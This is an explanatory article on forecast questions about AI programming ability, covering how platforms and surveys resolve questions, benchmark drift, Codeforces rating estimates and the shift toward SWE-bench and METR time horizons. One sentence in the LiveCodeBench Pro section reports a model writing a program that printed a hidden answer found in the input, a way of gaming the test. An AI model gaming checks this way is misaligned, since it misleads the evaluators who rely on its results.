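# AI coding forecast questions: from contest ratings to repository-level tasks

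## Forecast questions about AI coding and the measures they name

A forecast question is about a future event or quantity and has written rules for judging the outcome. Many such questions concern how well artificial intelligence (AI) can program. Forecasters are interested in programming because it is a large field of skilled work and because AI research depends on it, so a system that could do most of the coding might speed up the development of its successors. No single number measures how good AI is at programming, so question writers pick a specific quantity, such as the best published score on a test. The quantities they choose have changed several times since 2021.

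### Where forecasters answer

People answer these questions on forecasting platforms, in prediction markets and in surveys. One question that ran in all three was about the best score that any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from real software projects. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, included it in a survey. The prediction market Manifold and the forecasting platform Metaculus both ran it under the title *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*.

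Metaculus collects probability forecasts, which participants may revise until a question closes. It publishes the median as the "community prediction", giving more weight to recent forecasts. In the platform's own example, three people give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the remaining two. Some questions have a yes-or-no answer. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024* (RyanBeck, 2024) opened on 1 January 2024, closed on 31 December and "resolved", or was settled, as No five days later. Other questions have a number or a date as the answer. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), each forecaster spreads probability over dates up to the middle of 2062.

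After a question resolves, the platform scores each forecaster, and the scoring formula affects what people report. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts with a naive rule in which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct answer. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability *p*, their expected score is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This rises with *p*, so they maximize it by reporting 100% instead of the 70% they believe. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report has the highest expected score. One such rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which makes the expected score in this example 0.7 ln *p* + 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), with its maximum at *p* = 0.7.

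Manifold users trade shares in the answers to questions, using a play currency called mana that cannot be exchanged for cash. A YES share pays one mana if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a trader who sees a price of 0.50 and believes the true chance is 60% expects to gain 0.10 mana on each share. Buying YES shares pushes the price up, and the site displays the price as a probability. The reliability of that probability depends partly on liquidity, the amount of mana available to trade against, because one large bet can move the price a long way in a thin market. For the SWE-bench question, Manifold divided the possible scores into bands, such as 75% to 85%, and sold shares in each.

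A survey collects each person's answers within a fixed period and does not update them as news arrives. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the AI Digest survey, which drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 and let them skip any question. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the aggregate as the median of all respondents' medians. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so early and late respondents had different information.

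A survey's median forecast also reflects who responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey's respondents as mostly junior and recruited largely through X and a newsletter, with half of them expecting machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The Metaculus copy, *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, had a different weakness, because at one point it listed only four forecasters on the SWE-bench question.

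### Outcomes and indicators

The outcome is what the forecaster cares about, and the indicator is the measurable quantity the question uses in its place. For example, if the outcome is "AI can do a software engineer's job", the indicator might be "an AI system scores above 90% on SWE-bench Verified".

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria came true. The statement about the engineer's job fails because even a clairvoyant would need to know whether the job includes talking to customers, and whether a system still qualifies if a person has to rescue it once a week. The statement about the score passes if the writer adds a date and a source. When an outcome fails the test, Metaculus suggests asking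 several narrower questions that each cover part of it. Its example replaces the decline of the United States as a world power with questions on GDP rank, the dollar's place in foreign reserves and the public debt.

Treating a forecast of the score as a forecast of the job requires a further argument, which question writers sometimes supply. The background to Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* links that score to performance near or above a strong human engineer's on day-to-day bug-fixing, which is only part of the job. Every problem in the benchmark begins with a written issue, and Brand and Denain, in their review of the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, put most of the fixes at under an hour of work for a human engineer. Metaculus' *Question checklist* guards against one way of confusing the score with the job by having writers check that a question's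 headline is neither broader nor narrower than the criteria beneath it.

A question can ask about an outcome without any indicator by letting people judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute supplied a definition, but the answer depends on what panelists will say, which readers easily forget. A commenter under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to the panel's report. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would pick a "rapid progress" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030, and the report had presented the figure as a plain probability.

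### Five families of indicator

Most questions about AI coding draw on one of these:

- Contest problems and ratings come from competitive programming, in which sites such as Codeforces set short, self-contained puzzles against the clock and check the answers automatically. A question can name the share of problems that a system solves, or the rating that its results would earn among human entrants.
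- Repository benchmarks consist of repository-level tasks, which require changing an existing codebase and usually rely on the project's own tests as the check. The score is the share of tasks on which the system's changes pass.
- Freelance payouts start from programming jobs for which clients offered freelancers real money. The indicator is the amount, or the share, of that money attached to the jobs that a system completes.
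- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model's fitted success rate is a stated level such as 50% or 80%. Questions name either the horizon or its doubling time, the time in which the best measured horizon doubles.
- Productivity trials compare developers' work with and without AI assistance. They yield an estimate of uplift, the factor by which the assistance speeds up or increases a person's work.

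Forecast questions about the time horizons published by METR, a research group that tests AI agents, do not all use the same measure. Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026* resolves on the longest 50% horizon that METR has measured by the end of the year, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's 80% horizon. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because the model has to succeed more often, so a forecast of eight hours means something different for each measure.

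Scores also depend on test conditions, including the scaffold, the number of attempts and the inference budget. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. An inference budget is the computation, money or time a system may spend on a task during a test.

### How a question resolves

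Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecast question, including the source to consult. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Its administrators follow them wherever they can, and the question's background paragraphs normally don't affect the resolution.

The criteria for Manifold's copy of the SWE-bench question show how much a question writer has to settle in advance. AI Digest is the source. A score on the boundary between two bands goes to the higher one. The system may use scaffolds, but its computation may not cost more than paying a human to do the same task. Pass@k results do not count, because picking the best of several attempts requires access to the hidden tests, which an engineer fixing a real issue would not have. If there is evidence that training on the problems has substantially raised a score, the resolver adjusts or disqualifies it. There is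 no formula for the adjustment, so even these careful criteria leave the resolver some discretion.

Who decides how a question resolves depends on the venue. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a public question, and the platform rejects most proposals that would take them more than about 15 minutes. On Manifold, a market's creator resolves it and may use their own judgement, though moderators overturn a resolution in exceptional circumstances. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, resolved the AI Digest survey's questions and chose its scoring method. The AI Futures Project explains that he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard because of these roles.

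The source that a long-running question depends on may change or disappear before the question resolves. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that relies on one media outlet's reporting, which would have no clear answer if the outlet closed and the criteria contained no fall-back. Metaculus administrators try to replace a dead or inadequate source with an equivalent one unless the criteria forbid it. A question writer can also add a successor clause, which says what happens if someone revises, replaces or retires the named benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* has a clause that resolves the question on a new set of METR tasks if the set is clearly the successor to the old one and comparably difficult at each task length. Someone still has to judge what counts as comparable, and the criteria give Lifland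 the final decision.

If a question's criteria can no longer be applied, the remaining option is to annul it, which means closing it without an answer. Sites often show this as "N/A". Metaculus uses "annulled" only when the question is unclear but the facts are known, and uses "Ambiguous" when the facts are in doubt. Forecasters receive no score in either case. When a question is annulled on Manifold, the site returns traders' mana and takes back any profit from shares they had already sold.

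The result of a forecast question can depend on who resolves it, as one episode in the AI Digest survey shows. Respondents had forecast whether OpenAI would raise its reported risk levels in four categories of danger, and in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that defined them. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that two questions would have to resolve as ambiguous, one on persuasion and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the final results that Epoch AI published, the persuasion question is marked N/A, but the other is marked Yes.

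### Four forms of drift

Drift is a change over time in how well an indicator tracks its outcome. More than one form of drift may affect a question at once.

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the highest attainable score that further progress no longer shows. This usable ceiling is the highest score a capable system could reach without having seen the answers, and it is often below 100% because some tasks are broken. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task from the original SWE-bench whose test requires the exact wording of a warning that the issue text never mentions, so a competent programmer would almost certainly fail it. If eight of a benchmark's 100 problems were broken in this way, two systems of very different ability could both score 92.

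A score can also rise faster than the skill it is meant to measure. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's problems or solutions. Brand and Denain rate this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified, which draws on public code. Developers can get a similar effect without contamination by tuning their systems to the kind of task in a well-known benchmark. Some of the respondents whose reasoning Epoch AI reviewed expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified for this reason. If a model solved 85% of a test's published problems but only 60% of new ones written in the same way, its published score would overstate its skill.

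A benchmark's operator may change how the test is run without changing its name, and the same model may then score higher. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group made a major upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model can read and write) in its own version of the benchmark. Scores improved significantly, and Epoch AI re-evaluated key models and removed the older results from its default chart. A forecaster who had fitted a trend to the earlier scores would have mistaken part of the increase for progress by the models.

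Finally, the link between score and outcome can weaken even if the test is sound and nobody has trained on it. For example, scores on a bug-fixing test could double in a year while engineers keep handing the same tenth of their work to AI. METR built RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, to track the automation of AI research. Epoch AI raises this worry about it because the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves many parallel jobs and millions of lines of code. This form of the problem is the hardest to detect by reading the question's criteria. The source still publishes its number and the question resolves without dispute, so only evidence from outside the benchmark can show that the answer has become less informative about the outcome.

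## Codeforces ratings as a forecast target

Codeforces rates everyone who enters its programming contests based on their results, so an AI system's rating can be compared with human ratings. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it reported a rating of 2727. Manifold then hosted a market, *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces*, on whether any model would pass 3985 by the end of 2025. The market's creator gave that number as the best human rating at the time.

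### What a rating means

In a blog post, the founder of Codeforces, MikeMirzayanov, describes the ratings as very close to the Elo system, which is familiar from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the probability that one entrant finishes above the other. If A has rating *a* and B has rating *b*, the standard Elo formula is:

P(A finishes above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Two entrants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other, while an entrant rated 400 points lower has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%. Ratings of 2727 and 3985 differ by 1,258 points, which is 3.145 when divided by 400. Since 10^3.145 is about 1,400, the lower-rated entrant has a chance of roughly 1 in 1,400, or 0.07%.

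Before each contest, Codeforces calculates each entrant's expected place. This is one plus the sum of the entrant's chances of losing to each of the others, as a commenter under the founder's post explains. For example, an entrant rated 2000 who faces three rivals rated 1600, 2000 and 2400 has a 9%, 50% and 91% chance of losing to them, respectively, so the entrant's expected place is 2.5. The entrant's rating rises if they come first and falls if they come last. Points for solving problems quickly affect the rating only by determining the entrant's place.

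Codeforces also rates each problem after the contest. An entrant whose rating equals the problem's has a 50% chance of solving it, as Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Researchers can therefore estimate an AI system's rating from the problems it did and didn't solve, without placing it in a contest's standings.

### Estimated ratings and live ratings

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI estimated o3's rating from 12 simulated contests. The original contests took place between December 2023 and August 2024, after the cut-off date of o3's training data. For each problem, the system generated 1,162 candidate programs and ranked them with a learned scoring function. It could submit ten, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed the full set of tests.

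OpenAI then had to decide how many points each solution deserved, because Codeforces rewards speed and a model can attempt every problem at once. It used the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. The total gave o3 a place in each contest's standings. Finally, OpenAI looked for the rating that best explained those places, given the ratings of the human entrants, and got 2724, three points below the announced figure. (The paper prints the Elo formula without the "1 +", which would give two equally rated entrants a 100% chance each of finishing ahead.)

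The ranking step made a large difference on some problems. On one rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 candidates were correct. Ten candidates picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but o3's first submission passed.

A live rating would differ from this estimate in several ways. During a contest, people see only the results of preliminary tests, whereas the simulation told o3 whether a program had passed the full set. OpenAI argues that this matters little because the preliminary tests in these contests are usually strong and o3 rarely needed many attempts. OpenAI also chose which contests to include, and it left one out because grading its interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, was inconvenient. This may have helped o3 slightly, since Zheng and colleagues found that a related model was much weaker on interactive problems.

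Past contests also carry a risk of contamination. OpenAI dealt with it by using recent contests and searching the training data for the problems. A live contest protects better because the problems are new to everyone.

Zheng and colleagues use a different method, which scores each problem separately. Let *d* be a problem's rating and *r* the model's unknown rating. The chance of a pass is π = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400)), and *y* is 1 if the model's program passed and 0 if it failed. The estimate is the value of *r* that maximizes:

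L(*r*) = Σ [*y* ln π + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − π)] − (*r* − μ)² / 2σ²

The sum measures how well a rating fits the results. The last term pulls the estimate towards a prior guess μ, more strongly if σ is small.

Unlike a simple pass rate, this method corrects for difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, for example, solved 75% of the benchmark's "two pointers" problems and only 37% of its "segment tree" problems, but the segment tree problems were far harder, with an average rating of 2629 against 1777. After the correction, the model was rated 2495 on segment trees and 1923 on two pointers.

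Test conditions can change a model's estimated rating by hundreds of points. OpenAI reported 2719 for o4-mini when it could use a terminal and make several attempts. Zheng and colleagues got 2116 for o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, with one attempt and no tools. With a gap of 603 points, the Elo formula would give the lower-rated entrant a 3% chance of finishing above the higher-rated one.

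Zheng and colleagues varied the number of attempts to see where the gap came from. On its medium setting, o4-mini was rated 1793 with one attempt and 2334 with ten. They attribute the remaining gap of nearly 400 points mainly to the terminal, though they did not test this directly. A model with a terminal can compile its program, run the sample inputs and compare its answers with those of a slow but reliable solution. They also estimate that assuming a model types instantly, as some technical reports do, adds 200 to 300 points.

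### Contest results from AlphaCode to 2026

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and submitted ten. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. OpenAI's later systems relied more on reinforcement learning, which trained them to reason at length before answering. The same paper gives these estimates:

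| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The system divided each problem into the subtasks that earn partial credit, generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. It scored 213 out of 600 points in the live contest, placing it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. In a retrospective test on the same problems, o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions.

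By September 2025, AI systems were matching the best student teams in programming contests. At that year's world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the students' five-hour limit (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). The best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model. According to an update by Willison, it could run code but had no internet access.

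The Japanese site AtCoder holds two types of contest. Algorithm contests have right and wrong answers, like those on Codeforces, while in heuristic contests entrants compete for the best score on an optimization problem. At AtCoder's 2025 heuristic finals, an OpenAI model came second after losing an early lead. An agent from Sakana AI later won one of the site's regular heuristic contests. In July 2026, OpenAI's systems won both the heuristic and the algorithm finals. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that the system in the algorithm final solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. According to The Decoder, Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that its models could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

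A month later, AI systems also passed the top human score at the IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models, which its developers ran during the contest with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. They report a score of 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems. The best human score was 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports.

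None of these victories produces a Codeforces rating, but in February 2026 a Codeforces user, dhuamanilu (2026), posted that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached a rating of 3455 without tools. That would have been eighth in the ranking Codeforces displayed in May 2026. The person in first place had 3792, so the formula gives a system rated 3455 about a 13% chance of finishing above them.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

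A single rating doesn't show how performance differs between kinds of problem. To study these differences, Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests up to 25 April 2025. They captured each problem while its contest was running, before solutions appeared online. Medalists from programming olympiads then labelled each problem with the skills it requires.

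The LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark divides problems by rating into easy (up to 2000), medium (up to 3000) and hard (above 3000). The best model in the 2025 paper, o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems and 53% of the medium ones on its first attempt. No model solved a hard problem.

Models did best on problems that reward knowledge of standard techniques or careful derivation. On segment trees, combinatorics and dynamic programming, o4-mini-high performed above the level of a grandmaster, one of the site's top ranks. Models did much worse when the solution depended on noticing something unusual about the problem. Most had ratings below 1500 on game theory and on "greedy" problems, which require finding a simple rule for always choosing the best next step.

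One example is a game in which two players take turns repainting pairs of neighbouring cells. The winner depends on values that look irregular at first but eventually repeat in a cycle of 34. A contestant who spots the cycle can write the program in about 20 lines.

The medalists also compared 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in turning a correct idea into code. It failed the sample inputs in the problem statement 45 more times than the humans, partly because it couldn't run its programs before submitting them. Interactive problems were another weakness. In one case, o3-mini-high wrote a program that checked whether the input contained the hidden answer and, if so, printed it.

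Models have improved a great deal since that paper. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, on the aggregator site LLM Stats, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, which would imply about a one-in-three chance of solving a problem rated 3000. The figure needs checking against an official leaderboard, because the site lists only three models and links to the paper for the original LiveCodeBench, a different benchmark. The original includes easier problems and is close to saturation. On 1 September 2026, the top seven models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), which is labelled "Archived Benchmark", were within 2.3 percentage points of each other, led by Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.5%.

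### Three forecast questions

On Metaculus, 489 forecasters gave an AI a 0.8% chance of winning a Codeforces contest in 2024. The question, written by RyanBeck, resolved No. The Elo formula helps explain why such a low probability was reasonable even after o3 appeared. The winner must finish above every other entrant, including any of the world's best who take part. In early 2025 the person ranked tenth on Codeforces had a rating of 3431, according to a list beside the forum post *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings*. An entrant with o3's rating would have had about a 2% chance of finishing above that person alone. An AI system would also have had to enter a live contest, which OpenAI's simulations did not require.

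Manifold's traders were much more optimistic about 2025. In January they gave a 69% chance that a model would pass 3985 by the end of the year, though only three people had traded. The price was 42% on 31 January, with six traders, then back at 68% in April and down to 25% by 12 July, with 25 traders. Some of these swings were probably due more to the small number of traders than to news.

The other market, Manifold's *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*, was on the best score at the end of 2025, with the answers divided into bands. In April 2025, traders put 69% on the top band, 4000 or more, and only about 13% on everything below 3500. Reaching 4000 would have required a rise of nearly 1,300 points in a year. The bet had some basis, since OpenAI's estimates had risen by 1,916 points between GPT-4o and o3. But the 3455 reported for Gemini 3 Deep Think six weeks after the deadline would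 have fallen in the 3250 to 3500 band, which traders had given 8%.

The two markets had different resolution rules. The 3985 market could resolve YES only if an AI lab "announces and verifies" a rating above the threshold, but the criteria did not say who had to verify it. If a lab had reported 4050 from its own simulated contests, some traders would have accepted the simulation as verification, while others would have expected results from a live account. The top-score market explicitly allowed models that the public could not use. It also accepted "reliable sources", which its creator explained as sources that don't seem to be lying, so a lab's announcement could be enough.

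Traders do not seem to have priced in this difference in evidence rules. The 3985 market had a lower threshold than the 4000 market but required stricter evidence. In April the two prices were 68% and 69%, and someone who took the stricter rule seriously would have wanted a clearer gap between them.

Neither market specified how to estimate the rating. The 603-point difference between the two results for o4-mini is more than twice as wide as the 250-point bands in the top-score market, so a lab's choice of tools and attempts could have decided which band won. Another market, Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks*, limited reasoning to a million tokens per question and used o3's 2727 as one of its thresholds. Its creator said the target would stay the same even if OpenAI's final version of o3 scored differently. The market resolved YES.

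The word "superhuman" in the 3985 market's title was also a problem, because the top human rating had fallen to 3856 by early 2025 and was 3792 in May 2026. A model rated 3900 in early 2025 would have outranked every person in the ranking at the time and still missed the threshold. A question writer who cares about beating the best human can avoid this by comparing the model with the top rating on the day of the announcement.

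### Limits near the top of the scale

Codeforces ratings have no fixed maximum, but they become hard to estimate once a system beats everyone. If a model finishes first in every test contest, no finite rating fits best under OpenAI's method, because a higher rating always fits those wins slightly better. The same happens under Zheng and colleagues' method if the model solves every problem, except that the prior guess keeps the estimate finite. The estimate then depends heavily on that prior, so whether it exceeds 4000 depends partly on which prior was chosen.

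Even before this point, the problems provide little information about a system's rating. The hardest problems in OpenAI's 12 contests were rated 3500. A system rated 3985 should solve such a problem about 94% of the time, and one rated 4385 about 99% of the time. Telling the two apart would take many problems of that difficulty, and each contest has only a few.

Live ratings would at least standardize the testing conditions, but few AI systems have them. In Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?*, which also limits computing costs, the answer for a given period is 0% if nobody can find a qualifying automated agent on Codeforces. A reader who saw only the result could mistake missing entrants for a lack of ability.

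The contests may also be changing in response to AI. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 on more recent contests, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds. They suggest that problem setters may have started to target the models' weaknesses to discourage cheating, although the style of the contests may simply have shifted. Either way, a trend fitted to older contests would not have predicted the drop.

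It is unclear how well a Codeforces rating predicts performance on engineering work. Contest problems are short and self-contained, while an engineer usually has to understand and change code that other people wrote. OpenAI's results show that the two can improve together. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points above GPT-4o, o1 gained another 8.6, and o3 gained a further 22.8. Each gain was about two percentage points for every 100-point increase in Codeforces rating.

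This relationship is less reliable than it looks, because all the models come from one company, which was improving their general reasoning at the same time. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style coding tasks, o1-preview scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but o1 scored only three points higher than o1-preview despite a similar rise in rating. Some of the methods that raise a rating also have no obvious use outside contests. The selection strategy for o1-ioi added 407 rating points by choosing among many finished programs with the help of contests' public tests. Astra has no public tests, so this approach would not work there.

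Forecasters who want to measure algorithmic problem-solving still have few better sources of new, hard tasks than contest problems. Each contest brings new problems, and human results show how difficult they were. Judging on Codeforces is unusually strict because expert testers try to break the official tests before the contest, and entrants can submit inputs that expose faults in other people's programs. Inputs that succeed are added to the final tests.

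Question writers can keep these advantages by naming a contest and its conditions instead of a rating. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* required the same time limits and judging rules that people face and banned internet access, but did not otherwise limit computing power. The market resolved YES. These rules leave much less room for dispute than "announces and verifies". But after the IOI and AtCoder results of 2026, a new question about whether AI can win a major programming contest would have little uncertainty.

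## Why question writers turned from contests to repositories

AI systems first outscored the best human entrants at a major programming contest in September 2025. Question writers had started using repository benchmarks 18 months earlier, before contests became too easy.

### Questions by opening date

The oldest question in the table below is Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021). It concerns APPS, a collection of programming problems sorted by difficulty, and requires the AI to succeed on its first try. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (2022) is about the IOI. The first in the table about a repository benchmark is Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024). The latest contest question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future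 of AI Research*, which reports on a late 2025 survey.

| Opened | Venue | What the question asks about | Kind of indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2021 | Metaculus | When an AI will solve over 80% of competition-level problems | Contest |
| 13 September 2022 | Metaculus | When an AI will win IOI gold | Contest |
| 1 January 2024 | RyanBeck, on Metaculus | Whether an AI will win a Codeforces contest in 2024 | Contest |
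| 24 March 2024 | Metaculus | Best SWE-bench score before 2025 | Repository |
| August and September 2024 | Forecasting platforms | Scores on SWE-bench Verified | Repository |
| 30 November 2024 | Binksmith and colleagues | Best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025 | Repository |
| Around the end of 2024 | Manifold | Codeforces ratings by the end of 2025 | Contest |
| 20 November 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | Contest |
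| January 2026 | AI Futures Project and AI Digest | Doubling time of METR's time horizon in 2026 | Time horizon |
| 20 April 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | METR's 80% time horizon | Time horizon |

These are well-known examples rather than a full count, but they are enough to test some explanations for the change.

### Saturation came too late

Repository questions appeared before AI systems came close to the top of the contest scale, which suggests that question writers did not switch because contests had run out of room. The first SWE-bench question opened nine months before OpenAI announced o3's Codeforces rating. GPT-4o, released two months after that question opened, reached only the 11th percentile of human entrants by OpenAI's estimate. AI Digest also chose SWE-bench Verified before it knew about o3, since its survey opened about three weeks before the announcement.

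The announcement prompted new contest questions. Manifold's market on the top Codeforces score and its market on a "superhuman" rating both start from o3's rating of 2727. The big jump seems to have made the rating more interesting to bet on, at least while the best humans were still far ahead.

A year later, models still had plenty of room to improve on hard contest problems. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro in November 2025, the four leading models had each solved one of the 15 problems in the hard set, according to a commenter under the institute's post. The median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 would be 14%. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

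There is little sign that forecasters expected contests to saturate and become useless soon, which would have given question writers a reason to move early. A list beside RyanBeck's question shows that around October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would solve over 80% of competition-level problems was still May 2027. Some of the forecasts behind that median were probably stale, since people often go years without updating their forecasts on old questions.

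Every question in the table was already open by July 2026, when OpenAI's systems won both of AtCoder's finals and saturation was a serious problem for contest questions.

### Interest in automated engineering and AI research

A better explanation is that some question writers cared about outcomes that contests measure poorly. Binksmith and colleagues said they wanted to follow "key markers of AI progress" while people disagreed about whether progress was stalling. They said they included RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks, because people who disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate often disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. They called RE-Bench "one of our best current indicators".

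Epoch AI describes the survey as a way to track an "AI 2027 worldview", in which the automation of AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and to serious risks. About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Epoch AI considers SWE-bench Verified clearly relevant because AI research involves a lot of coding. Contests also involve coding, but they don't involve working on an existing codebase.

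Researchers were also unsure what to conclude from measurements of AI's research ability. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Respondents predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, in several hypothetical cases. The survey shows that demand for this kind of evidence lasted, though it took place long after the first SWE-bench questions and so can't have caused them.

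Not every question writer interested in AI research chose a repository benchmark, though. The Forecasting Research Institute called performance on hard coding tasks "a useful indicator of potential capability increases in self-improving AI R&D". Its aim was close to AI Digest's, but it used the older kind of indicator and asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, whose problems come from contests.

Other question writers kept using contests because they were interested in whether AI could find new solutions. The creator of Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* argued that AI systems could retrieve existing knowledge but could not "navigate complex state spaces to arrive at new solutions". Contest problems suit that question because they require new solutions and a computer can check the answers. Fixing a bug in a familiar Python library would probably be a worse test.

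At least one question writer asked traders to forecast the link between contests and jobs. A Manifold market, which appeared in a list of related questions in January 2025, asked whether "entry level" AI programmers would be in use in industry less than two years after a model became superhuman on a competitive programming benchmark. Traders gave this a 73% chance. Someone could have been very optimistic about contest ratings and still bet NO because they doubted that the ratings would soon matter for employment.

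### A steady supply of scores

SWE-bench Verified was also convenient for forecast questions, which need a number that someone will publish before the deadline, because AI developers often published their scores on it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often put it first in announcements of new models, and that some people's job was to raise the score.

The benchmark's public leaderboard let traders see within weeks when progress slowed. In the comments under Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, one trader reported that the top score had risen from 54.2% to 62.2% in December 2024, gained a couple of points in early January and then stalled for over 30 days. A later comment reported more than two months without an improvement.

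Any developer could submit a system to the SWE-bench leaderboard, which accepted only results from a single attempt. AI Digest wanted that rule anyway, and the market's creator remarked that the match was lucky. Codeforces ratings had no comparable record. OpenAI published both a Codeforces rating and a SWE-bench Verified score for o3, but laboratories had to simulate contests to get a rating, and there was no standard way to do it.

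The supply of scores doesn't fully explain the choice of indicators either, because AI Digest also chose some with few available scores. By May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had only an approximate RE-Bench score for the leading model, read off a graph and covering five of the seven tasks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. They seem to have accepted poor data on these benchmarks because the subjects mattered to them.

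The dates cannot fully separate these two explanations, because in 2024 SWE-bench was closer to real engineering than contests were and also had many published scores. Most likely, writers chose which benchmarks to consider based on their interest in engineering and AI research, and the regular publication of scores made SWE-bench an easy choice among them. This account fits the AI Digest survey best, because its authors explained their aims in the most detail.

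### AI Digest's two surveys

The clearest change of target came between AI Digest's surveys for 2025 and 2026. The item labelled "Software Engineering" was the best score on SWE-bench Verified in the 2025 survey and the doubling time of METR's time horizon in the 2026 survey.

According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the 2025 survey had 11 main questions. None was about a programming contest. Five were about benchmarks: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). Four were about the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models. The other two were about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

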